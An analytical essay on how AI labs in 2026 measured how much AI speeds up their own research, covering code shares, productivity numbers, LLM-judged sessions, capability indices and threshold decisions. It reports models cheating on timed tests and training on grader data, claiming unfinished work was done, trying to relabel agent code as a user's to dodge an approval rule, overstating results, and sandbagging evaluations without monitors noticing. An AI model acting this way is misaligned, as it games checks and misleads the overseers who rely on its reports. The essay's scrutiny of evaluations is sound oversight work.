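Company records avoid some of the problems with surveys because nobody has to estimate their own productivity or worry about how their answer will look. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. AI clearly does most of the coding at Anthropic, but these numbers are compatible with anything from a small speed-up in research to a very large one.

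### How to calculate a code share

A code share is the amount of code that AI wrote divided by all the code in the count. Suppose a team adds 1,000 lines to its main codebase in a week, and its records credit Claude with 700 of them. Engineers typed 100, and another 100 came from ordinary software that generates code automatically. Claude also wrote the last 100, but the records missed this. The team could report several different shares:

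- 70% (700 of 1,000 lines), straight from the records
- 78% (700 of 900), leaving out the automatically generated lines
- 89% (800 of 900), after also crediting Claude with the lines the records missed
- 92% (1,750 of 1,900), after adding 1,000 lines of throwaway scripts, 950 of them by Claude.

Anthropic's figures for spring 2026 differ for the same reasons. As of May, Anthropic credited Claude with more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code. Its leaders had publicly given an estimate of 90% or more, but that included scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's lines and the lines not credited to Claude include automatically generated code. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, uses the leaders' estimate, though the article explains the difference.

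Other published shares cover different code. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* gives an estimate of about 90% for the codebase of Claude Code, only one of Anthropic's products. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of public commits on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. But 2.6 million is only 0.9% of the 275 million weekly commits it reports for GitHub as a whole. If both counts are right and cover the same period, most commits are private, and the choice of denominator changes Claude Code's share by a factor of nearly five.

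Whether a forecast came true can also depend on which code is counted. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged the prediction wrong even on the charitable reading that it was only about Anthropic, and substantially more wrong if it was about all professional software engineering.

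### From 8x to 45x

| Period | Claude's share of the code | Code per engineer per day, relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Low single digits | 1x |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | | 2.5x |
| First quarter of 2026 | | 5.8x |
| Second quarter of 2026 | More than 80% of merged lines (May) | 8x |
| Third quarter of 2026 | More than 90% of contributions (September) | Over 45x |

The figures up to the second quarter come from Anthropic's report on AI that builds itself. The last row comes from the registration statement Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) took its headline from that filing.

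Code per engineer rose by a factor of 1.4 from the first quarter to the second, then by a suspiciously large factor of at least 5.6 from the second to the third. Some of this may be real growth, but the earlier figures count merged code and the later one counts contributed code. If "contributed" includes scripts and experiments, as the leaders' estimate did, then the 8x and 45x figures measure different things, and the true rise in the third quarter could be much smaller.

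The two columns together give a rough check on the shares. If Claude wrote 80% of the code when output was 8 times the 2024 level, the remaining 20% came to 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who now spend much of their time directing and reviewing Claude are unlikely to be typing more code than they did then, so much of the remainder was probably generated automatically or written by Claude without credit. With a 90% share and 45 times the output, the remainder would be 4.5 times the 2024 total, which people are even less likely to have typed. If engineers were still typing half as much as in 2024, AI's true share at 45 times the output would be about 99%.

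Anthropic describes the 8x both as an average and as the output of "the typical engineer", but a few people running many agents could raise the average without changing the typical engineer's output. If nine people in a team of ten merge twice as much code as before and the tenth merges 62 times as much, the average is 8x. The average also depends on who counts as a contributor. Anthropic's chart includes everyone who wrote any code in the previous twelve months, so salespeople who started making small changes with Claude's help would pull the average down.

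Investors had reason to care about these numbers. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, raising between $56 billion and $63 billion. In Mowshowitz's reading of the original filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic describes a business built around "closing the loop", with AI improving itself, and warns that it would lose to its rivals without it. Companies can be liable for false statements in such a filing, which is a good reason to trust the count but doesn't make it a better measure of productivity.

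### Why most of the code can mean a small speed-up

Suppose writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time and AI does 80% of it without taking any of the engineer's time. That saves 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the engineer's time, so by Amdahl's law the engineer is at most 1 ÷ 0.76 = 1.32x as fast. If AI wrote all the code, the limit would be 1.43x.

The gain is smaller if the engineer has to check the code. If checking and fixing it takes half as long as writing it would have, AI saves 12% of the engineer's time, and the speed factor is 1.14x. The gain is also smaller if AI writes the easy lines, as it may. If the 80% of lines that AI writes used to take only half of the coding time, AI saves 15% of the engineer's time even with no checking, and the speed factor is 1.18x.

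These limits apply to an engineer who does the same mix of work as before and gets help only with coding. The same share of AI-written code can go with a much larger gain. For example, if an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and Claude now writes 80 of them, total output is unchanged. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 400, output is five times as high. Claude's share is 80% in both cases.

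Code per engineer can distinguish these two cases, but it measures quantity and not quality, so Anthropic thinks its 8x figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a later analysis of METR's first trial, ten developers who had done tasks both with and without AI added about 1.8 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6), though the tools were much older. If the same factor applied at Anthropic, 8x the lines would be about 4.4x the functionality.

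Longer code probably can't explain most of the recent growth, though. Claude was already writing much of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per engineer was 2.5x. If longer code alone had raised that to 8x by mid-2026, the same functionality would have to take about three times as many lines as it did two quarters earlier. A more likely problem is Cadillac tasks, such as building tools that nobody needed much.

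Anthropic says it does not reward people for how many lines of code they write. That removes one reason to produce useless code, but engineers may still enjoy producing a lot of it or overestimate its value.

### Review and code quality

More code adds to the review bottleneck at Anthropic. Staff also come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. As one response to the bottleneck, Claude now checks every proposed change to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. Anthropic ran this automated reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

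That is a useful result, but it doesn't measure false alarms, which take up engineers' time. The bugs also came from older code, much of which people had presumably written. Claude may be worse at finding mistakes in code it wrote, since whatever led it to make a mistake could also lead it to miss that mistake.

Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed. If they are right, the code counts for late 2025 overstate the gain more than the later ones do, because engineers had more to fix. But problems in a codebase can take months to appear, so it was early to judge the 2026 code.

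OpenAI also warns against reading too much into these counts. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), the company says its researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these measures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. A November report in the same series, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), covers how researchers divide their time as well as how many lines they change. Time records like these would help a lot with the calculations above, which depend heavily on the assumption that coding takes 30% of an engineer's time.

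In its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research below 2x and credited Claude with a "large majority" of its merged production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

### Coding sessions that Claude judged

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds at the tasks staff give it. Another copy of Claude reads the record of each Claude Code session and marks it as a success if the agent clearly did the user's tasks without needing corrections. The company sorts the tasks into four levels of difficulty, from trivial jobs to open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what an answer would look like. The success rate on the open-ended problems rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

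A rise of 50 percentage points is hard to dismiss, and unlike the code counts, this measure doesn't go up just because Claude writes more lines. But it depends on the judge, which is given the session and not what happens to the work afterwards. Suppose Claude succeeds in 60 of 100 sessions, and 40% of the failures look like successes because the bug turns up a week later. The judge then counts 60 + 16 = 76 successes. Newer models could also get better at making failed work look finished, which would raise the measured success rate even if the real one stayed the same.

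Staff behavior can also affect the result. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected Claude, redirected it and taken over from it less and less often over the past year. The natural explanation is that Claude makes fewer mistakes, but busy engineers may also check less of its work. People also hand over harder problems once they trust a model with easier ones, which would make the improvement look smaller than it is.

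Converting the success rate into a speed factor requires knowing how long the tasks would have taken by hand. Anthropic gives one example, in which a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken an engineer two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, that is a speed factor of 8x to 12x. But if an engineer faced one such problem in a month of 20 working days and did everything else at the usual speed, the month's work would go only about 1.1x as fast.

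### Choosing the next step in research

Most of these records concern carrying out tasks, but research also requires deciding what to try next. To test models on such decisions, Anthropic took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments where the researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

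The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of these moments and Mythos Preview's in 64%. With 129 moments, the 95% confidence interval for the 64% is about 56% to 72%.

Anthropic says this isn't a fair comparison of models and people, because it chose moments where it knew the person had done badly. Almost any different idea has a decent chance of looking better than one the judge knows failed. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

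We can't average the two results without knowing how common each kind of moment is. If researchers went astray in 10% of moments and did well in the rest, the judge would prefer the model in 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% = 24% of them. The judge would prefer the model half the time only if researchers went astray in about 68% of moments. A random sample of moments would give a much better estimate of the overall rate than two sets that Anthropic picked for their outcomes.

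The 20% result is some evidence that the judge wasn't simply favouring suggestions from other copies of Claude. The check is incomplete, because the judge also knew that those researchers' choices had worked out, and hindsight could push the first result up and the second one down.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge. It suggests that newer models are better at noticing when an investigation is going wrong. That could help a researcher who can recognise a good suggestion and ignore a bad one. The rise is only weak evidence that a model could run the investigation alone, because the model would also have to get the other moments right.

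### Time savings from transcripts

METR's transcript-based estimates of time saved, like Epoch AI's estimates from finished code, are only upper bounds on the productivity gain. The method replaces the employee's estimate with a model's. Concern for reputation doesn't bias the model's estimate, and the same instructions can be applied to thousands of tasks, but neither estimate is based on observing the same work done without AI. The model's estimate may also fail to account for what the employee already knew. For example, a bug that looks like a day's work from the transcript might have taken an hour for the person who wrote the code.

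Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample is large, but it includes fewer than two sessions per person over seven months, while users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Such data can show what people typically use Claude Code for, but a productivity estimate needs data on each person's whole week, including meetings and work done without Claude.

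### The work that Claude led

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure that is closer to its AI research threshold. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The measure does not require full automation, because Claude can lead work that people supervise. It is still much stricter than counting code, which is presumably why the result is far below 90%. People evidently still lead a lot of the work for which Claude writes the code.

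It can be hard to say who led a project. In a demonstration that Anthropic published in April, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings. In 800 cumulative hours, and with about $18,000 of computing, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Raters could reasonably disagree about whether Claude or the people who set the goal led this project.

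A yes-or-no rating can also make gradual change look sudden. If a rater counts a project as led by Claude when Claude makes more than half of the decisions, and Claude's share in a typical project grew from 45% to 55%, many projects would start to count as led by Claude at about the same time. The rise from less than 1% to 26% in six months is therefore poor evidence about when the figure might reach 50% or 90%, though it very likely reflects a large real change.

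The 26% doesn't convert directly into a speed-up either. If Claude took over 26% of the old work without using any human time, and people did the rest without AI, the staff would be 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35x as fast. People also use Claude for the work they lead, which would make the true gain larger, but some of the work Claude leads may be Cadillac tasks, which would make it smaller.

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them data comparable to what its own risk assessors have. The outside evaluators would monitor measures like this one and could check how well the models' ratings agree with those of people who know the projects.

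METR has seen more of Anthropic's records than the public has. According to Lorica, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining them, including data on unreleased models' performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's published assessment to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Code counts are probably easier to publish because they reveal so little about how the company improves its models. Even the redacted evidence was inconclusive, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

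## How Anthropic weighed the evidence in its 2026 decisions

Between February and September 2026, Anthropic repeatedly judged that its models were below its AI research threshold, but the evidence it used kept changing. In February, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. By August, it was relying on a new engineering test and on indicators that it redacted from its public risk report, and it was less confident in its judgment.

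### February: Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic once used to show that a model could not do AI research, so Anthropic relied mainly on the staff survey. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), agreed with the decision but was alarmed that it depended on a survey of employees. He thought that Anthropic's system for making such decisions had broken down, and that every other company's was worse. METR also agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this largely on evidence from outside the company.

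A survey could at least address the threshold Anthropic had in mind, which was whether AI could replace a junior researcher. The policy Anthropic adopted later that month also includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, but employees can't observe how fast the company would be moving without AI.

### A benchmark index for the pace of progress

For Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic still ran its task tests. The model met every threshold that represented four or eight hours of human work, and two of the three that represented 40 hours. It missed the third, for writing a compiler, because it passed 77% of the complex tests and needed 90%. It also cheated in two new ways. In one test it moved the real computation outside the timed part of the program, and in another it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded those runs from the scores.

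With its task tests saturated, the company introduced an index that combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Anthropic adapted it from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, and added benchmarks of its own. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it puts students and exam questions on a common scale. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

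1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Models don't have to take every test, because the shared difficulty scale connects those that took different ones. Anthropic's version used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks.

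Suppose a is 0.2. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model 5 points more capable scores 73%. On a benchmark whose difficulty is 20 points below the first model's capability, the same two models score 98.2% and 99.3%. Progress is hard to measure with a test that easy. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, so the model's index score was unusually uncertain.

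To look for acceleration, Anthropic plotted its best models' scores against time and fitted one straight line before a chosen break and another after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

The higher ratio depends almost entirely on one new model that came out two months after the previous one. If the same gain had taken three months, the ratio would have been about 2.9. The result also depends on which benchmarks go into the index, which Anthropic considered its greatest uncertainty. Anthropic repeated the analysis with groups of benchmarks and models removed. It also reran the analysis as of each earlier release to see whether every new model looked like a break in the trend when it first appeared.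 Anthropic concluded that progress had sped up in the period before Mythos Preview, but it didn't know whether that would continue.

Anthropic uses the index mainly to rule out acceleration, reasoning that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. That works for its threshold, which requires progress to be double both the fastest past rate and the rate the company would otherwise expect, but it doesn't show how much AI contributes. Suppose good ideas are getting harder to find, and progress without AI would have slowed from 15 points a year to 7.5. If AI doubled that pace, the index would still rise by 15 points a year and the trend would look normal.

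### Anthropic's reasons for denying that AI had doubled the pace

By April the index had sped up, so Anthropic had to explain why AI wasn't responsible. Most of the four reasons it gave depend on evidence from its own staff.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they confirmed that the AI models of the time had not given them significant help. Anthropic considers this the most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the research details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers some more detail.

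The interviews are better evidence than a general productivity poll because they concern specific advances that the respondents made themselves. If people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR's first trial suggests, it is fairly reassuring when they say it helped little. But researchers may prefer to take credit for a discovery. Someone who correctly says an idea came from a person might also not count the weeks AI saved on the code and experiments leading up to it. The interviews also can't cover gains that Anthropic didn't identify.

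The second reason is timing. Progress up to Mythos Preview reflects the models Anthropic used to build it, and Mythos Preview's own contribution would appear only in its successors. Anthropic inferred that even if AI had caused the speed-up, the evidence would count against an earlier model. Greenblatt objects in his post for Redwood Research that this is backward, because if weaker models had already sped up progress a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more. He considers this a minor or moderate problem with the assessment.

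His objection seems right. A backward-looking measure can't show that a new model is below the threshold, and an AI-driven doubling under the previous model would be a reason to declare the threshold crossed. A better argument for Anthropic's conclusion starts from Greenblatt's guess that Opus 4.5 gave the company a serial labour acceleration of about 1.3x. He models this as speeding up overall progress by only about 10%, far too little to explain even the lower slope ratio. This argument works whichever model the evidence is about, but it depends on Greenblatt's guess.

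The third reason was that a 4x gain in productivity doesn't produce a 4x gain in progress. That is true, but Anthropic also estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift. This estimate is one of the weakest parts of the assessment and fits badly with its later figures.

Finally, early claims that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries by itself looked weaker after Anthropic investigated them. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, reconstructing the full timeline made it harder to say who deserved the credit. This is useful evidence that the model was not replacing senior researchers. It is weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because a model that reliably carries out other people's ideas might double that pace through thousands of small savings, without making any discoveries itself.

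### The judgement of one officer

Anthropic said its main reason for the decision, rather than any of these arguments, was that staff had used Mythos Preview extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who makes the final determination under its safety policy, made this qualitative judgement by talking with employees and watching how research was going.

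Anthropic believes this was an informed decision but says it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". It published examples of the model's mistakes to convey the intuition behind it. In one, a user asked for a tutorial on optimizing programs for a particular kind of chip. The user caught four errors and twice asked for a fact-check, but the model still left mistakes in the text.

A well-informed officer can combine evidence that no formula captures, such as a respected engineer's remark that the model is useless for a certain kind of problem. But outsiders can't repeat the officer's judgement, and a different officer might have reached another conclusion from the same conversations. The judgement also shares the main weakness of the staff surveys, because the officer's impression came largely from employees.

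Outside testers found some evidence for both sides. They had Mythos Preview work on an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. They estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to find, build and test those four. But the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The problem was unusually easy to check, which favours AI, but the testers had so little time that they regarded the result as a lower bound.

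### June: Mythos 5

By June, Anthropic had stopped reporting a staff survey and turned to records of people using the model. It had Claude search 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 41, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In 16, it reported that work was finished or tested when it wasn't, and in nine, it tried to get around something that had blocked it.

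One engineer asked the model to monitor a change to a live product. The model checked for only one kind of error and reported "no error signal at all". When the problem came to light, it undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. Another user wanted help getting a code change approved. Changes written by an AI agent needed two approvals, so the model followed a note in its own memory to label the work as the user's. That would have reduced the requirement to one approval, but a permission check stopped it.

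These records improve on the survey because they don't depend on anyone's memory or sense of their own productivity. Anthropic considers them a significant reason to think that Mythos 5 couldn't replace its staff. But an unchecked guess in 4.6% of uses is hard to interpret without knowing how often employees do this. The examples also can't show whether the model had doubled the pace of progress.

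To judge the pace of progress, Anthropic returned to the index, on which Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9. Anthropic interpreted these scores as the old rate of progress continuing from a higher starting point, and as inconsistent with gains that compound from one model to the next.

The numbers fit that interpretation. A gain of 2.4 points in the nine weeks between the two releases is about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old slope. Double that pace would have produced a gain of 4.7 points. Each score has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 4 points on either side, so if the errors are independent, the true difference could be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 8. The two scores probably share some of their error, which would narrow that range, but nine weeks was still too short to tell a normal pace from a doubled one.

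Anthropic also cited internal measures of how much AI was accelerating its research, which combine estimates of productivity with data on usage and output. It published only some of them, for competitive reasons. Anthropic interpreted them as showing that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement, and that AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling. That is compatible with quite large gains for individual researchers. In Greenblatt's central model, the 2.5x gain that Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code output would make overall progress about 1.4x as fast.

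METR tested Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. But METR said its tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's ability, and its view that progress was roughly on trend relied partly on information from Anthropic. METR gave an outside opinion about replacing researchers but did not independently measure how fast Anthropic was progressing.

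Although Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold, it restricted what the public could do with it. Fable 5, the general release of the same model, has safeguards that detect attempts to speed up frontier AI development, such as building the systems for large training runs or designing AI chips. When these safeguards trigger in Anthropic's apps, a weaker Opus model answers instead. Anthropic worried about accelerating other developers who might lack comparable protections. So it considered the model useful enough at AI research to withhold some of that ability from competitors, while its own researchers continued to use the model.

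### July: Opus 5

Anthropic used the same two arguments for Claude Opus 5 in July, but it now described AI assistance as "short" of doubling the pace of progress, rather than "well short" as in June. Anthropic didn't explain the change, and one word is weak evidence, but it fits with the lower confidence in the August report.

Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the index, slightly above Mythos 5, though the difference was well within the margin of error. It was the first Opus model to score above the old trend. Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive and did not see it as further acceleration. A rough calculation that extends the old trend to July puts Opus 5 about 5 points above it, compared with about 1 point for Opus 4.7 in April. That would mean the Opus models improved about twice as fast as the old trend over those 14 weeks. But this may have been a one-time catch-up with the Mythos models,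 and the margins of error are large enough to change the result considerably.

Staff evidence played a small part in this decision. Anthropic argued that employees would have adopted Opus 5 faster if it were much better at AI research than its index score suggested. Employees' choice of model is probably harder to distort than their survey answers. But they could already use Mythos 5, so slow adoption suggests only that Opus 5 wasn't much better than Mythos 5.

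In a separate experiment on biology research, Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice. One run produced 17 unranked designs after dropping part of the goal, and the other got stuck checking its own work and produced nothing. Three runs are limited evidence, but they show that two models with almost the same index score can differ a lot on a long, open-ended project.

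### The August risk report and CoBench

In mid-August, Anthropic published its second risk report, covering February to July. It kept its rating of "low" for the risk from automated research, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that it did so with less conviction. Webull reports that Anthropic found AI assistance had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

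To assess whether models could replace researchers, Anthropic now had CoBench, which tests models on real past engineering problems. The bar for substitution is 85%. Mowshowitz lists scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for a model identified only as Model 2.

CoBench avoids several weaknesses of the February survey. Anthropic can give every model the same problems and compare the scores with a bar, so the answer doesn't depend on who responds or how they understand the question. The best score was 22 points below the bar, which leaves plenty of room for error.

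Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview on CoBench, which is odd because it did better on the index and on most of the task tests. Chance could explain this, since a gap of 4.5 points between two equally good models would be common on a test with, for example, 100 problems. CoBench may also measure something that improved less between the two models, which would make it a useful check on the index.

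The bar itself is harder to justify. A model that solves 85% of problems would solve five in a row only 44% of the time, so it might still need a lot of help with a long project. But as with the replacement question, a model could fall well short of the bar and still speed up research enormously. CoBench also uses past problems, which somebody had already decided were worth working on, so it is better evidence about replacing engineers than about replacing the people who choose what to research. Nor can Anthropic use it to determine whether progress has doubled.

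For that, Anthropic relied on indicators that it redacted from the public report, so readers can't check them. The indicators also lag behind events. Suppose AI made progress 1.2x as fast in February and 1.9x as fast in August, with a steady rise in between. A six-month average would be about 1.55x, well below 2x, even though the company was about to cross that threshold. Research from August might also take months to show up in a finished model.

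Uncertainty in the estimate matters more the closer the company is to its threshold. By Brinsa's account, the private version put the central estimate just below 2x, and METR's October assessment implies about 1.8x from AI alone. With estimates that close to the threshold, there is a substantial chance that the true value is above it. Anthropic's conclusion that it was below the threshold may have been the most likely answer in August, but the evidence was much less reassuring than in February.

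| 2026 | Model or report | Index score (95% interval) | Anthropic on a doubling caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8) | Multiplier below 2x |
| June | Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | "Well short" |
| July | Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | "Short" |
| August | Risk report | | Significantly faster, not yet twice as fast |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | | In line with current trends |

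The score for Mythos Preview is from June, when Anthropic recalculated the index with newer data.

For Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated AI research as low and judged that the model accelerated research in line with current trends. METR's pre-release tests were consistent with this. But being on trend was less reassuring than before, because if AI's contribution was already just below a doubling in August and still growing, a model that only continued the trend could take the company over the threshold.

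### Direct tests of research ability

In late 2026, several outside groups tested how well models do research, which gives a partial check on what Anthropic's staff had reported.

In a November report for METR, Kinniment and colleagues measured the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that models can complete half the time. On new tasks with answers that a computer can check, public models reached up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the figure was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This fits fairly well with employees' reports earlier in the year that models couldn't manage a week-long task by themselves. At that doubling rate, models would reach a 40-hour week about two months later. But the employees were talking about ambiguous tasks, and a model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable enough to do a job.

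Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gave two models a harder problem. They had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, using thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups, a problem similar to the poor grasp of evidence that Anthropic's employees had complained about in Mythos Preview. The 2% is striking because Fable 5 has the same underlying weights as Mythos 5, although its safeguards against AI development could have interfered with some of its work.

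In November, Epoch AI also graded six recent models on tasks from its own research. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released earlier that month, averaged 82% against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. None of the models fully met that standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas and stop after their first attempt. These results support Anthropic's position that its models can't yet replace its researchers, at least for the kind of research Epoch AI does.

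The main evidence against the staff's impressions is about judgement. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 plan experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Anthropic's employees had listed "taste" as a weakness in February and April. In June the company still thought that AI was helping mostly with engineering, but by October that was no longer true on tasks like these.

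This also weakens Anthropic's April argument that scarce computing power would hold back the gains from faster researchers. An AI that plans better experiments gets more out of the same chips. In Greenblatt's central model, using computing power 2.3 times as efficiently would by itself make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. Combined with Kwa's estimate that researchers are 2.5 times as productive, it would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. That calculation may count some gains twice, and results on eight tasks might not carry over to the largest experiments at a frontier company.

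## What OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely on

OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely mainly on task tests, most of which had stopped being useful to Anthropic by early 2026. Neither OpenAI's September 2026 assessment of AI research ability nor Google DeepMind's from November 2025 cites a staff survey or any measure of internal uplift. In November 2026, OpenAI rated its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at its High level for AI self-improvement. Two months earlier, Anthropic had judged its newest model to be below its own threshold. Both judgments could be right, because OpenAI's threshold is probably much lower.

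### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI introduced its current tests with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. One of the older tests was becoming saturated, and another turned out to include problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), all three GPT-5.6 models were below High. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, describes the five tests in detail.

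| Test | Task | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Resolve 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | Share of bugs resolved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | Speed compared with a baseline, if the kernel is correct |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one chip | Share of the baseline training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model in five hours on one chip | Share of the gap to a finished version closed |
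| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank among strong AI-written solutions |

The debugging test is the closest to everyday research at OpenAI. Each bug originally took experienced researchers hours to days. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41 bugs), which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for High. The text of the card doesn't include a number for the threshold or an explanation of how OpenAI chose it. OpenAI is more open about some of its biology tests. For one of them, the bar is the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists with PhDs.

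The test has only 41 bugs, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's score runs from about 63% to 88%. If the threshold was 85%, for instance, the result would not be strong evidence that the model was below it. The test also leaves out bugs that OpenAI's researchers did not notice or could not fix. However, it includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. These tasks test judgement better, since noticing that something is wrong can be the hardest part of research.

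The other scores are harder to relate to research. On NanoGPT, the best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains the model in 27.62% of the baseline time, or 3.6x as fast. This factor measures the speed of a training run and not of a researcher, because it doesn't include the time a person would need to find the same improvements. OpenAI adds that success on such a small setup doesn't show that a model can design and operate training runs at frontier scale. PostTrainBench Lite caps its score, so a model that beats the finished version scores the same as one that only matches it.

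All five tests also depend on the model doing its best. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. This finding comes largely from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it is not evidence that the model held back on the research tests. But a low score is less reassuring when a model can hide underperformance.

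The card's self-improvement section contains no staff survey, usage data or code counts. OpenAI publishes some of this information in its separate reports on research acceleration.

### The High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17, 2026, 75 days after the card for GPT-6 Astra. It covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and OpenAI rated only the first at High. The card lists the evaluations used to assess the High level separately from "additional informational assessments", which suggests tests were still central to the decision. OpenAI also seems to have its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the kind of index Anthropic uses to track the pace of progress.

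OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at this level that it is deploying externally, so an internal model may have reached High earlier. An unreleased model can't help an outsider build a weapon, but it can speed up OpenAI's own research, so for this threshold the date of first internal use arguably matters more than the release date.

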